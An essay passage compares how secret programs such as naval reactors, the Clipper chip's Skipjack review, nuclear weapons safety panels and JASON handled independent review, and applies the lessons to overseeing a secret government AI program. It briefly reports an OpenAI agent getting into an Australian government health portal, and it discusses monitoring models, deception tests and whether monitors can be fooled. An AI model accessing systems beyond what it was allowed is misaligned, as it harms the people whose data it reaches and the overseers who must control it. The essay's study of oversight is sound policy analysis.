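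### Naval reactors

The US Navy's nuclear propulsion program is probably the best evidence that a secretive organization can be candid about danger. It has run reactors on submarines and ships since the 1950s, for thousands of reactor-years, without a known reactor accident that harmed a crew or released large amounts of radioactivity. The reactor designs are classified, but GAO auditors who examined the program's land-based sites in 1991 found no significant safety deficiencies.

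Two American nuclear submarines have sunk, the *Thresher* in 1963 and the *Scorpion* in 1968. The Navy does not attribute either loss to a reactor accident, although the *Thresher*'s reactor probably shut down during the emergency and left the crew without full power. The program later changed its procedures so crews could restore power faster.

Secrecy cannot explain this record, because the Soviet navy was at least as secretive and did much worse. Reactor accidents killed sailors on the *K-19* in 1961 and the *K-27* in 1968, and ten people died in 1985 when a submarine's reactor exploded during refuelling near Vladivostok. Soviet authorities kept all three accidents from the public for years.

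Admiral Hyman Rickover ran the American program for more than thirty years, until 1982. He both built the reactors and policed them, the same arrangement that discredited the Atomic Energy Commission. But because he stayed so long, he couldn't leave problems to a successor, as a manager who expects to move on in three years can. He interviewed candidates for officer training himself. He also kept representatives at shipyards who reported directly to him and required commanding officers to write to him about problems, including small ones, so warnings could reach him without passing through a chain of managers.

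Outsiders could also check some of the results. The committee of experts that advised on civilian reactor safety also reviewed naval designs, and the program has published yearly figures on radiation doses to its workers and radioactivity around its bases. Foreign governments can take their own readings when a ship visits. In May 1968 Japanese monitors detected unusual radioactivity near the submarine *Swordfish* at Sasebo. The United States denied that the submarine was responsible, but Japan could dispute this with its own data. The two sides never fully settled the question.

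A secret AI program could copy much of this, including a long-serving director, reports that skip the chain of command and published safety statistics. Rickover's conservatism would be harder to copy. He preferred proven designs and changed them slowly, so his staff had years to learn how each one failed. Frontier models change every few months, and the leaders of a program racing another country would have little patience for a director who wanted to keep using an older model.

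### The cases nobody can study

Three failures and two successes do not show how often secret programs understate their risks. Historians know about the A-12 program because it collapsed and about the RBMK reactor because one exploded. They would have no records to study from a program that reported its risks honestly, fixed its faults and stayed secret.

In a hypothetical set of 100 secret programs, 10 hide a serious fault. Six of those 10 end in a public disaster or inquiry, and historians get good records of only 4 of the 90 sound programs. Six of the 10 programs they can study are then faulty, so they might conclude that 60 percent of secret programs hide serious faults when the true figure is 10 percent. Historians could also underestimate the rate, because some faults never come to light.

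A few secret programs get a favourable review in public. BloombergQuint's *Secret $97 Billion Bomber Praised by Pentagon's Watchdog* (2017) reports that auditors approved of how the Air Force set the requirements for its B-21 bomber. It also quotes the Congressional Budget Office as saying that secrecy made an independent cost estimate difficult. Bad news can also become public without a disaster, as it did when a panel with security clearances reviewed the safety of American nuclear weapons in 1990.

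The space shuttle is a useful comparison for secret programs because it was run in the open. NASA flew it in front of television cameras, and managers still badly underestimated the danger. After the *Challenger* broke up in 1986, Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission of inquiry, found that some managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

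So people can fool themselves in full public view, and secrecy is not what makes them optimistic. It may do more to prolong their mistakes. Feynman's commission published its findings about four months after the *Challenger* accident. Eleven years passed between the Leningrad accident and Chernobyl, and the rods took another year to come out. These are only two cases, and *Challenger*'s engineers had also failed to stop the launch. But the comparison fits the A-12, where the right analyst waited two years for access and then found the problem quickly.

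### Private companies and the OpenAI dismissals

AI companies have most of the same incentives. Their staff own shares, their managers want to release products before competitors do, and they usually test their own models. They can also be slow to report bad news. After an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health statistics portal in June 2026, the prime minister complained that the company had taken "way too long" to tell his government, according to the Canadian broadcaster Global News.

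However, companies have duties to investors that government programs do not. The A-12's two builders, General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas, had agreed to split profits and losses equally, and American law required both to report expected losses to their shareholders. In the summer of 1990 General Dynamics reported a loss of $450 million. McDonnell Douglas reported none, because it counted on future savings and on claims against the government that it had not yet filed. The chairman of the House Armed Services Committee noticed the difference and asked the inspector general to find out why. If the Navy had built the A-12 itself, he would have had no quarterly reports to compare.

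Companies can also dismiss people who know about a risk. Korbak, Wang and Balesni believe OpenAI did this to them, and both sides have set out their case at length.

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In posts reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company gave its reason for firing him only verbally and didn't specify what he had said to METR or when. He believes he was really fired because he had spent months warning that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to preserve that ability, and the three researchers wrote that he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Wang warned that colleagues who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups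 "could be next". On October 8 the three wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, asking the company to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors in.

OpenAI replied the next day in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026). Its research leaders denied that safety concerns had played any part and wrote that an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. They said the company forgave good-faith mistakes and was completing contracts with outside safety assessors. They also agreed with the researchers that the whole industry should ensure that frontier models can still be monitored.

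thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, a commentary sympathetic to the three, collects some of their earlier public remarks. Balesni had written, while at OpenAI, that AI was more than 10 percent likely to kill everyone. Korbak had said that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. These posts give some support to OpenAI, which had evidently tolerated harsh criticism from both men. They are also compatible with the researchers' account, if what the company stopped tolerating was their contact with METR rather than their opinions.

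The dispute resembles Tamplin's. In each case an employer said it had ordinary reasons for acting against a researcher who had embarrassed it, and outsiders could not see the evidence. Tamplin's colleagues could at least judge his published estimate for themselves. OpenAI's staff have only been told that three respected colleagues broke a rule about talking to outside evaluators, which some of the remaining staff also need to do. A cautious employee might reasonably say less to those evaluators even if OpenAI's account is true. The company could reduce this effect without publishing anyone's personnel file by telling staff exactly what they may share with METR and whom to ask when unsure.

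## Can reviewers with security clearances replace independent critics?

Korbak and OpenAI could at least argue in public about what he had been free to tell METR. In a classified program, the law would determine what he could say, and METR's staff would need security clearances before anyone could tell them anything useful. One compromise is to keep the work secret but give some outside experts clearances to examine it and report back. American governments have used cleared reviewers for decades, on ciphers, nuclear weapons and surveillance, so there is a record to judge them by.

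### What a clearance gives and what it costs

A cleared reviewer can read the test methods, examine both failed and successful tests, and question the engineers. This often lets the reviewer judge how many unsafe systems the tests would miss. In an AI program, the reviewer might also examine the weights and training records, which no outsider could legally possess.

Good access can make up for small numbers. Suppose each of five cleared reviewers has a 20 percent chance of finding a dangerous flaw, while each of 300 outsiders, who know only older models, has a 0.2 percent chance. Ignoring shared blind spots, the five would find the flaw 67 percent of the time and the 300 would find it 45 percent of the time. If both groups looked, they would find it 82 percent of the time. A government that had to choose one group would do better with the five. Today it can use both, but a ban that exempts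 the state would gradually take away the outsiders.

In exchange for access, reviewers must let officials check what they write about the program before publishing it. Officials may approve a conclusion but cut the evidence for it, so readers have to trust the reviewer much as they would otherwise have trusted the program. Officials also tend to choose the question reviewers address and set the timetable. A government that wants to limit leaks will also keep the group of reviewers small.

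The government can also end a reviewer's access. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to a security clearance, and that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the reasons for denying one. The best-known person to lose a clearance was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos during the war and then chaired the committee of scientists that advised the Atomic Energy Commission. In 1949 the committee recommended against a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb, and in 1954 the commission revoked his clearance. The case against him rested largely on his past communist associations and on lies he admitted telling security officers, but the charges also included his opposition to the bomb. The US energy secretary voided the decision in 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer died, because the process had been unfair.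 In the meantime, other advisers had good reason to think they could lose their access for giving unwelcome technical advice.

### Five cryptographers and a secret cipher

The closest thing to a controlled comparison between cleared reviewers and outsiders comes from the Clipper chip, which the US government announced in April 1993. The chip would strongly encrypt phone calls while letting police listen in with a court order. Each encrypted call carried an extra piece of data, the access field, from which officials could recover that call's key. To do this, they needed another key specific to the chip. Two separate agencies each held half of that key, an arrangement called key escrow.

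The NSA designed Skipjack, the cipher inside the chip, and kept it classified. Because outsiders could not examine it, President Clinton promised that respected outside experts would see the details and report publicly. The government invited eleven people, on condition that they obtain a clearance and discuss their findings without revealing how the cipher worked, and six of them declined.

The other five were Ernest Brickell of Sandia National Laboratories, Dorothy Denning of Georgetown University, Stephen Kent of the technology company BBN, David Maher of AT&T, and Walter Tuchman, who had led the IBM team that designed DES. In *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report*, Brickell, Denning and colleagues (1993) found no significant risk that anyone would break Skipjack in the next 30 to 40 years by trying every key, and no significant risk that anyone could break it with a shortcut. They added that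 the cipher would stay strong even if an attacker knew its design. The government wanted the design secret for other reasons, chiefly to stop people from building devices that used Skipjack without the access field.

Any reader could check the reviewers' argument about trying every key. Skipjack's keys were 24 bits longer than those of DES. If the cost of computing halved every eighteen months, Skipjack would take 36 years (24 × 1.5) to become as cheap to break as DES was in 1993. The argument has held up well. The machine that found a DES key in 56 hours in 1998 would have needed about 100,000 years to find a Skipjack key at the same speed.

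The conclusion about shortcuts required more trust. The report came out 37 days after the reviewers first met, and they wrote that a full evaluation would have taken many years of work. So they mostly examined how the NSA had designed and tested the cipher. The agency told them that dozens of its people had tried to break Skipjack, many for at least a year. The five reviewers also ran some tests of their own, partly on an NSA supercomputer with help from NSA programmers, and Denning included suggestions from Martin Hellman, the outside critic of DES. They checked for weak keys and statistical patterns, and considered whether differential cryptanalysis would work.

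A review like this is less reassuring the more it repeats the program's mistakes. In the earlier example, a stricter second examiner whose mistakes were entirely separate from the officials' cut the risk after a favourable report from 17 percent to about 4 percent. If that examiner relied on their tests half the time, and in those cases missed whatever the officials had missed, the risk would fall only to about 11 percent.

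The five reviewers also had connections to the government. Brickell worked at a nuclear weapons laboratory, Kent already knew some of the NSA's classified ciphers, and Maher was working on AT&T's use of the chip in a telephone device. Their experience helped them evaluate Skipjack much more thoroughly in five weeks than people without it could have. But it also meant that people who distrusted the NSA had little reason to be reassured by the review.

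They postponed the key-escrow system to a later report, because parts of it were still being designed.

### Matt Blaze and the access field

Matt Blaze was a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories when he began studying Clipper. He had no access to the secret cipher. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011), Blaze recalls that most objections to Clipper at the time were either political or needed classified information to settle, so he looked for a question he could answer with the hardware alone. He asked what would stop someone from using the strong cipher without giving the government a usable access field.

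Blaze experimented with a device and found that its safeguard was too weak. A patient user could produce an access field that the receiving device would accept but the police could not use, and the cipher would still protect the user's messages. He wrote this up in April 1994, and *The New York Times* put it on the front page.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), successor to the bureau that adopted DES, did not dispute Blaze's result in its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*. The statement correctly pointed out that he had found no way to read anyone's messages and that his method, which could take about 28 minutes, was too slow for an ordinary phone call. It also said that government researchers had known users could defeat the access feature and had accepted this because defeating it would take substantial time and trouble.

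If that is true, the cleared reviewers may have known too, because NSA staff had briefed them on the access field at their first meeting. But their published report dealt with the cipher, and the public learned about the weakness from someone who had not agreed to keep it secret.

Blaze was not a fully independent critic. His employer, AT&T, was the only company that ever made a full product with the system, and the NSA had invited him to its headquarters and given him the device. He asked whether he could publish whatever he found, and to his surprise the agency agreed. Some AT&T executives were unhappy about his paper, but the managers of Bell Laboratories backed him. His freedom to publish therefore depended on two institutions that had reasons to stop him, and both let him publish. A secret program might not give a critic permission to publish before it knows what the critic will find.

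Blaze believes Clipper would have failed even without him, because the special chips were expensive and keeping a huge store of keys was dangerous.

### What the public found in 1998

On June 24, 1998, after Clipper had failed, the government declassified Skipjack. Biham, Biryukov and colleagues (1998) report in *Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm* that they finished their first analysis the next day. By July 2 they could break a version with three of the cipher's 320 simple mixing operations removed, finding the key in seconds on an ordinary personal computer.

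Skipjack scrambles a message in 32 steps, called rounds. By October 12, Eli Biham was announcing an attack on 31 of them (Metzger, *New papers from Eli Biham*, 1998). *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials* (Biham, Biryukov and Shamir, 2005) explains the method. The attacker starts with pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and looks for differences that can never appear several rounds later. If a trial key would produce one of these impossible differences, the key must be wrong and can be discarded. The attack did not work on the full cipher, and it was only slightly faster than trying every key, so it posed no practical threat.

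| Review | What the reviewers had | Finding | Not examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared panel, 1993 | The secret design, and five weeks with its makers | No significant risk to the cipher | The escrow system, which it postponed |
| Blaze, 1994 | A working device, but no secret design | Users could defeat government access | The cipher |
| Public analysts, 1998 | The declassified design | An attack on 31 of 32 rounds | The escrow system, by then abandoned |

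The cleared panel was right about the question it answered, and nobody in 1998 proved otherwise. But it gave the public no idea of Skipjack's security margin. An engineer who learned in 1993 that the cipher was strong might have acted differently on learning that it would be theoretically weak with one round fewer. The NSA may have known exactly how many rounds it needed and used no more, which would show great skill, or it may have been a little lucky. The five reviewers might have been able to tell which, but they couldn't have explained it publicly because the design was secret.

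This is only roughly a controlled comparison. The 1998 analysts had five more years of published research to draw on and no deadline. Blaze studied a different part of the system, so he did not find something the panel had looked for and missed. Three reviews of one chip are too little evidence to rank the reviewers by talent.

The difference in scope still matters for a secret AI program because its managers could ask cleared reviewers whether a model has been tampered with, but never ask whether the system that monitors the model can be fooled.

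### Bob Peurifoy's seventeen years

Cleared review has a better record in nuclear weapons safety, though it took a long time to start working. Early American bombs had electrical parts that could behave unpredictably in a fire or a plane crash. In 1961 a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and according to the physicist Sidney Drell, a single switch prevented one of its two hydrogen bombs from exploding at full power.

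Engineers at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for most of a weapon's non-nuclear parts, had worked out a remedy by 1972. They put two strong switches in the firing circuit that each closed only on a specific signal. Next to the switches they put a weak part designed to fail early in a fire, so that the weapon would stop working before heat could damage the switches. They also recommended an explosive that is much harder to set off by accident. Bob Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development in 1973, read the accident reports, and decided that the country was "living on borrowed time".

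The essay *Case study*, published on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes what Peurifoy did next. Its writer interviewed two participants, relied a good deal on Eric Schlosser's book *Command and Control*, and admits to fairly low confidence in the details. Peurifoy used his authority to require the new safety features in every new design. He also wanted the government to modify or retire the older weapons, but he couldn't order that himself. Sandia's managers objected that this would imply their earlier work had been imperfect. In 1974 his superior, Glenn Fowler, put the concerns about the older weapons in a letter to the Atomic Energy Commission. Peurifoy recalled that the letter infuriated officials in Washington because they could no longer claim not to know.

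Starting in 1975, his colleague Stan Spray showed burned circuit boards to anyone who would come. By one estimate, more than 5,000 people from outside Sandia saw these briefings over fifteen years. Spray remembered the audiences as generally receptive, but budgets and weapons changed little. In September 1980, a bomber loaded with nuclear missiles caught fire at Grand Forks, North Dakota, and the wind happened to blow the flames away from the missiles.

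Peurifoy then helped recruit Gordon Moe, a consultant who no longer depended on any of the agencies, to lead a federal review in 1988. Moe reported that attention to safety had waned, and his report was received coolly too. The breakthrough came in 1989, when Peurifoy got half an hour with Senator John Glenn during Glenn's visit to Sandia. Glenn took the matter to the energy secretary. In the spring of 1990, *The Washington Post* published a series of articles for which Peurifoy was a key source, and in June Defense Secretary Cheney removed the most worrying missile, the SRAM-A, from bombers on alert.

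That May, officials were still publicly assuring a Senate committee that all the weapons were now safe. The directors of the three weapons laboratories then gave testimony that undercut this claim, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Warhead Safety Problems Cited* (1990).

Peurifoy understood the weapons, had access to the secret reports and was right, which is all that supporters of cleared review could ask of an expert. He still needed about seventeen years and the help of a senator and the press to get officials to act on his warnings. Schlosser writes that Peurifoy kept to the secrecy rules, even as he criticized officials for using them to cover up mistakes, and regretted not having been braver.

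### The Drell panel

The House Armed Services Committee then chose three senior physicists to conduct an independent review, as von Hippel describes in *Nuclear Warhead Safety and the CTB*. Drell, of Stanford, chaired the panel. The other members were John Foster, a former director of the Livermore laboratory, and Charles Townes, of Berkeley. All three had advised the government or worked for it at a high level.

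The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990) shows how candid cleared reviewers can be. The reviewers praised the military's care in handling weapons and noted that no accident had ever produced a nuclear explosion. They also wrote that serious problems had gone unattended for at least a decade after people knew about them. An earlier review had found it "distressing" that engineers identified ways to make the weapons safer in 1973 but the government did not begin modifying them until 1984. At the start of 1990, only a quarter of the stockpile had a safer explosive.

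The panel explained why the existing reviewers had not fixed this. The military service that would use a weapon always chaired the two groups that checked its safety, and most of their members reported to that service, so an officer who pressed a safety concern might harm his own career. The panel proposed "Red Teams" to challenge each design. No member could belong to the team that had developed the weapon, and one of the two nuclear design laboratories would lead the review of the other's work. The Red Team could take unresolved disputes with the designers to the secretaries of defence and energy. The panel also wanted to require designers to show that a weapon was safe, rather than let them rely on a lack of evidence that it was dangerous.

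The public could read all of this. A separate section on individual weapons stayed classified. Von Hippel, a physicist outside the program, could infer from hints in the public part that some warheads might produce a nuclear yield if their explosive went off at a single point. Ray Kidder, a Livermore physicist advising other members of Congress, indicated that the problem was with artillery shells.

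Kidder and the panel mostly agreed about what was wrong with existing weapons but disagreed about what to do next. The panel wanted the laboratories to explore completely new, safer designs. Kidder thought these would need a very large number of nuclear tests and doubted they were worth it. Von Hippel traced the disagreement partly to the questions Congress had asked. The committee had asked Drell's panel about safety, while the members who wanted a ban on nuclear testing had asked Kidder how many tests safety would require. The panel's three eminent physicists, who had full access, therefore answered honestly but left out the number of tests, which mattered a great deal to other people. Readers noticed the omission because Kidder, who also had access, had reported to somebody else.

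By 1995 even the Los Alamos Study Group, a critical group, thought the panel's concerns had largely been met. In *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, it credited much of this to the retirement of older weapons. But the panel could only advise. It had asked for an urgent review of the Trident II submarine missile, whose W88 warheads lack the safer explosive and sit close to a rocket motor that can detonate. The Navy kept the W88, and when engineers refurbished it three decades later, they again used conventional explosive instead of the safer kind.

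The panel had advantages that reviewers of an AI program might not get. A congressional committee with power over the budget had chosen it. The Cold War was ending, so the military could more easily retire weapons. Peurifoy's long campaign had also shown the panel which problems to examine.

### JASON and the ageing plutonium

Drell also belonged to JASON, a group of academic scientists that has studied technical questions for the US government since 1960, mostly in summer. Most members have clearances and keep their university jobs. JASON chooses its own members, which is unusual for a government advisory body.

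In 2006 JASON reviewed how long plutonium lasts in a nuclear weapon. Plutonium slowly damages itself as its atoms decay, and officials had worried that the plutonium cores of American warheads, called pits, might become unreliable after 45 to 60 years. If so, the country would need a large factory to replace them. Scientists at Los Alamos and Livermore had sped up the ageing by mixing in a kind of plutonium that decays much faster, then measured how the metal changed. JASON examined their work and concluded, in the public summary of *Pit Lifetime*, that the plutonium in most types of weapon had a credible minimum lifetime of more than 100 years, and that there were clear ways to deal with the problem in the others.

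JASON's review of the old plutonium pits made it much harder to justify a big new factory on the grounds of their age alone. The laboratories' own results supported the same conclusion, so JASON did not uncover an error. But Congress had more reason to believe the good news when it also came from professors who would not be running the factory or the experiments. The review was useful because JASON had access to the classified data and could make its conclusion public.

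The public usually gets less than that. Most of JASON's work is classified or restricted, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *JASON Abides* (2020). When the group returned to the subject in 2019, its study was classified, according to Defense Daily's *NNSA Extends JASONs Contract for One Year*. Outsiders got a short letter in which JASON said that research on ageing had received too little priority over the previous decade and urged the government to resume making pits soon. Without the full study, they could not easily tell how much JASON's view of the plutonium itself had changed.

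### Two ways to get rid of reviewers

Because JASON picks its own members, a government that dislikes its advice cannot replace them with friendlier people, though it can stop paying. In the spring of 2019 the Pentagon moved to end the open-ended agreement through which it had long commissioned JASON's studies, Defense News reported in *Pentagon confirms it is ending the Jason advisory contract* (2019), though it might still ask for the group's help. The Federation of American Scientists wrote at the time that the reasons remained obscure even to insiders, so calling this punishment for unwelcome findings would be a guess.

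JASON survived because it had other customers. The agency that maintains American warheads paid $5 million that June for three studies, Defense Daily reported. Members of Congress protested, saying they had long relied on JASON's independent advice, and Congress then told the Pentagon to use the group on an ongoing basis. The Pentagon's next budget request included no money for JASON, so the House added $3 million.

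The Pentagon is paying for JASON's work again. In March 2026 its research office ordered a year of administrative support for the group, worth up to $7 million, according to HigherGov (2026), a company that tracks government contracts. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs several federal research centers, provides the support under a contract that was due to expire on August 27. HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete* (2026) reproduces a May notice about a successor contract. According to the notice, JASON had about 70 members, and the Pentagon planned to consider only research centers tied to the government or to universities because it wanted management free of conflicts of interest. The group has recovered, but in 2019 one official was able to interrupt a relationship of nearly sixty years.

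The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which undercut the claim about 54 foiled plots, had a stronger legal position but has fared worse. Congress created it by statute, with five seats and a full-time chair, and its members could publish their disagreements. In its 2014 report on phone records, two of the five members wrote separate statements explaining why they disagreed with the majority's view that the program was illegal and should end, so readers could compare the arguments of people who had seen the same secret files.

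But the president appoints the board's members, with the Senate's consent, and the law does not expressly require him to have a reason for dismissing them. In January 2025 the White House removed the three Democratic members. That left one Republican, and the board needs a quorum of three to begin investigations or issue reports as a board. Two of the dismissed members, the lawyer Travis LeBlanc and the computer scientist Edward Felten, sued. A federal judge ruled in their favour that May, but an appeals court put the ruling on hold in July, which left the board without a quorum.

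A government can therefore weaken any of these reviewers, either by dismissing them or, where it can't, by withholding what they need to do their work. The table compares the four bodies on the points that would matter most for an AI program.

| Body | Who chose the reviewers | What the public received | How the government could end the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipjack panel | The agency promoting the cipher's use | A report on the cipher only | By inviting nobody to the next review |
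| Drell panel | A committee of Congress | Most of the report | By ignoring it, since it sat only once |
| JASON | JASON's own members | A minority of its reports | By not renewing a contract |
| Oversight board | The president and the Senate | Detailed reports with dissents | By dismissing members |

None of the four could order a program to stop. Outside critics cannot do that either, but they don't depend on contract renewals, and a professor dismissed from a panel can still write articles. A ban on publishing and teaching AI research would remove this protection.

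### Research centers as assessors

Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the NSA both helps set the secret tests and decides which AI models they cover. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026), Mingyan Liu objects that nobody with the right expertise is in a position to catch the agency's mistakes. Liu makes the most concrete current proposal for AI, which is that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centers as outside assessors. Contractors run these centers, but the centers depend on federal money. Four of them, at MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Carnegie Mellon University, have already done suitable work.

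This plan is strong on access. The centers have cleared staff and secure buildings, so they could examine the secret tests themselves, which hardly anyone outside the agencies can do now, and they could start fairly soon. Liu also argues that the centers would have no stake in the result, because their agreements with the government restrict outside work and so keep them from depending on money from the AI companies whose models they would assess.

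That is an advantage over the White House accord, which lets each company choose its own auditor, but only if a private company builds the model, because a center paid by the government is then independent of the developer. Under a ban that exempted the state, the government would build the model and the center would be assessing its own sponsor. This difficulty is general. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026) notes, without meaning to criticize, that each center must have a long-term relationship with the agency that supports it, and that people presume this relationship helps it give independent advice.

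A center with secure funding can sometimes tell its sponsor unwelcome things without fearing for next month's salaries. But Sandia, Peurifoy's laboratory, is one of these centers too. It had the long-term relationship, the secure funding and the right answer, and its own managers were still reluctant to tell the sponsor. The NSA sponsors the center that Liu names at the Institute for Defense Analyses, so if that center assessed the NSA's AI tests, the agency would be paying for the check on its own work. The institute also hosted the Skipjack reviewers in 1993, at a supercomputing research center that is now part of the same group.

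Government officials with clearances would still make the final decision. This is sensible if the assessors' disagreements reach someone who can act on them, but much less so if they stay in a file at the NSA. Congress could improve the plan at little expense by requiring each center to send its full assessment to the intelligence committees and to publish a short unclassified statement whenever it disagreed with the agency. Outsiders would then learn that a dispute existed, even if they could not learn what it was about. Congress could also bar an agency from choosing a center that it sponsors.

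### A board that could say no

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* addresses the harder case, in which the US government itself builds the strongest models. Its writer, Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, asks how to make such a project less dangerous, without arguing for or against it. Her main answer is a board of technical experts with the legal power to approve or block important steps, such as training a new model or giving an existing one wider permissions. The project would have to present a safety case before each new stage of development.

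No body in the table had that kind of power. If the board could stop a training run, its members would not need to spend years briefing people or wait for a senator to visit. They could also rely less on publicity, which matters in a project where very little could be published. Peurifoy had a little of this power. He and his colleague Bill Stevens refused to approve new weapons that lacked modern safety features, and new weapons got those features more than a decade before the old ones were dealt with.

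The rest of the design addresses several failures in the historical record. The project would have internal auditors, and the team estimating the risk of catastrophe would be separate from the people responsible for keeping it low. Technical staff would have to report at regular intervals, after each large increase in computing, and whenever a model showed any of a list of worrying abilities. They could also dissent through a protected channel, where a representative would speak for them so that they could stay anonymous. Hastings-Woodhouse insists that this channel should resolve disputes and not merely record them. Sandia's briefings drew thousands of people, which would have counted as a great success if the only goal were to pass information on.

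She also suggests copying a system that American intelligence agencies have used since 1959 for urgent warnings. In its first year, it cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one. But a faster line would not have changed the minds of the A-12's managers, who reported bad news more slowly than that even though they could have telephoned.

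The board's independence would depend on how its members could be removed. If the president appointed them and could dismiss them at will, they might lose their jobs after blocking a training run, especially if a rival country seemed to be catching up. Congress could write fixed terms and protection from dismissal into the law, but the dispute over the oversight board shows how uncertain such protection is for officials in the executive branch. Congress might do better to give some of the work to reviewers in the legislative branch. GAO's head serves a fifteen-year term, and only Congress can remove him. GAO couldn't approve or forbid a training run, since that is an executive decision, but its auditors could see the board's records and tell Congress if the president had overruled the board.

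A review board funded from the project's budget can lose staff after an unwelcome decision, as Tamplin did at Livermore. A separate line in the federal budget would make such cuts harder to carry out quietly.

Even a well-protected board would report mainly to people who already supported the project. Most of the channels Hastings-Woodhouse describes carry information upward, to the project's leaders, auditors and risk team. A member who lost a vote could explain their reasons to colleagues, and perhaps to Congress, but not to outside researchers who might notice that the majority had misunderstood an experiment. The right to publish a dissent would help only if the board could describe the disagreement without giving away secrets. This looks feasible for some AI questions. For example, without revealing anything about how to train a model, a member could write that the tests for deception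 had covered only short tasks.

### Where the next reviewers would learn

At first there would be plenty of candidates. A program with 50 cleared reviewers, each serving ten years, would need five new ones a year. In the earlier example with no new training, about 400 of the original 10,000 outside experts would be left after twenty years, enough to fill those places. But all 400 would have learned their skills before the ban, on models that were by then at least twenty years old, and most would be near the end of their careers.

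Reviewers with security clearances can draw on outside knowledge when open research is strong, as the Skipjack panel did. One attack the panel considered, differential cryptanalysis, was public only because Biham and Shamir had published it a few years before. Without that work, the reviewers would have had to learn about the attack from the agency whose cipher they were checking. JASON benefits in the same way because its members spend most of the year on open research and can bring in methods that a program's own staff have not thought of.

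A government can also manage without an open field, as the United States did with nuclear weapons. Nobody could study bomb design at a public university, and the program trained its own critics. Among them were Foster, who had run Livermore, and Peurifoy, who spent his career at Sandia. The United States also kept two rival laboratories to design warheads. Drell's panel thought it extremely important to keep both, because their calculations relied on rough approximations and a separate team might catch the resulting errors. A secret AI program could likewise build two laboratories that used different methods and reviewed each other's models. This would be expensive, but it would give young researchers current models to practise on and a professional reason to find faults in the other laboratory's work.

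Two such laboratories would still answer to one government, and might hire from the same few graduate schools or use AI reviewers with the same faults. To bring in people who think differently, the program could invite university researchers for a year or two at a time. They would come from alignment and interpretability, if the law still allowed open research on those subjects, and would need months to learn how the current models differed from the public ones. Afterwards they could return to teaching but could not tell their students what they had seen.
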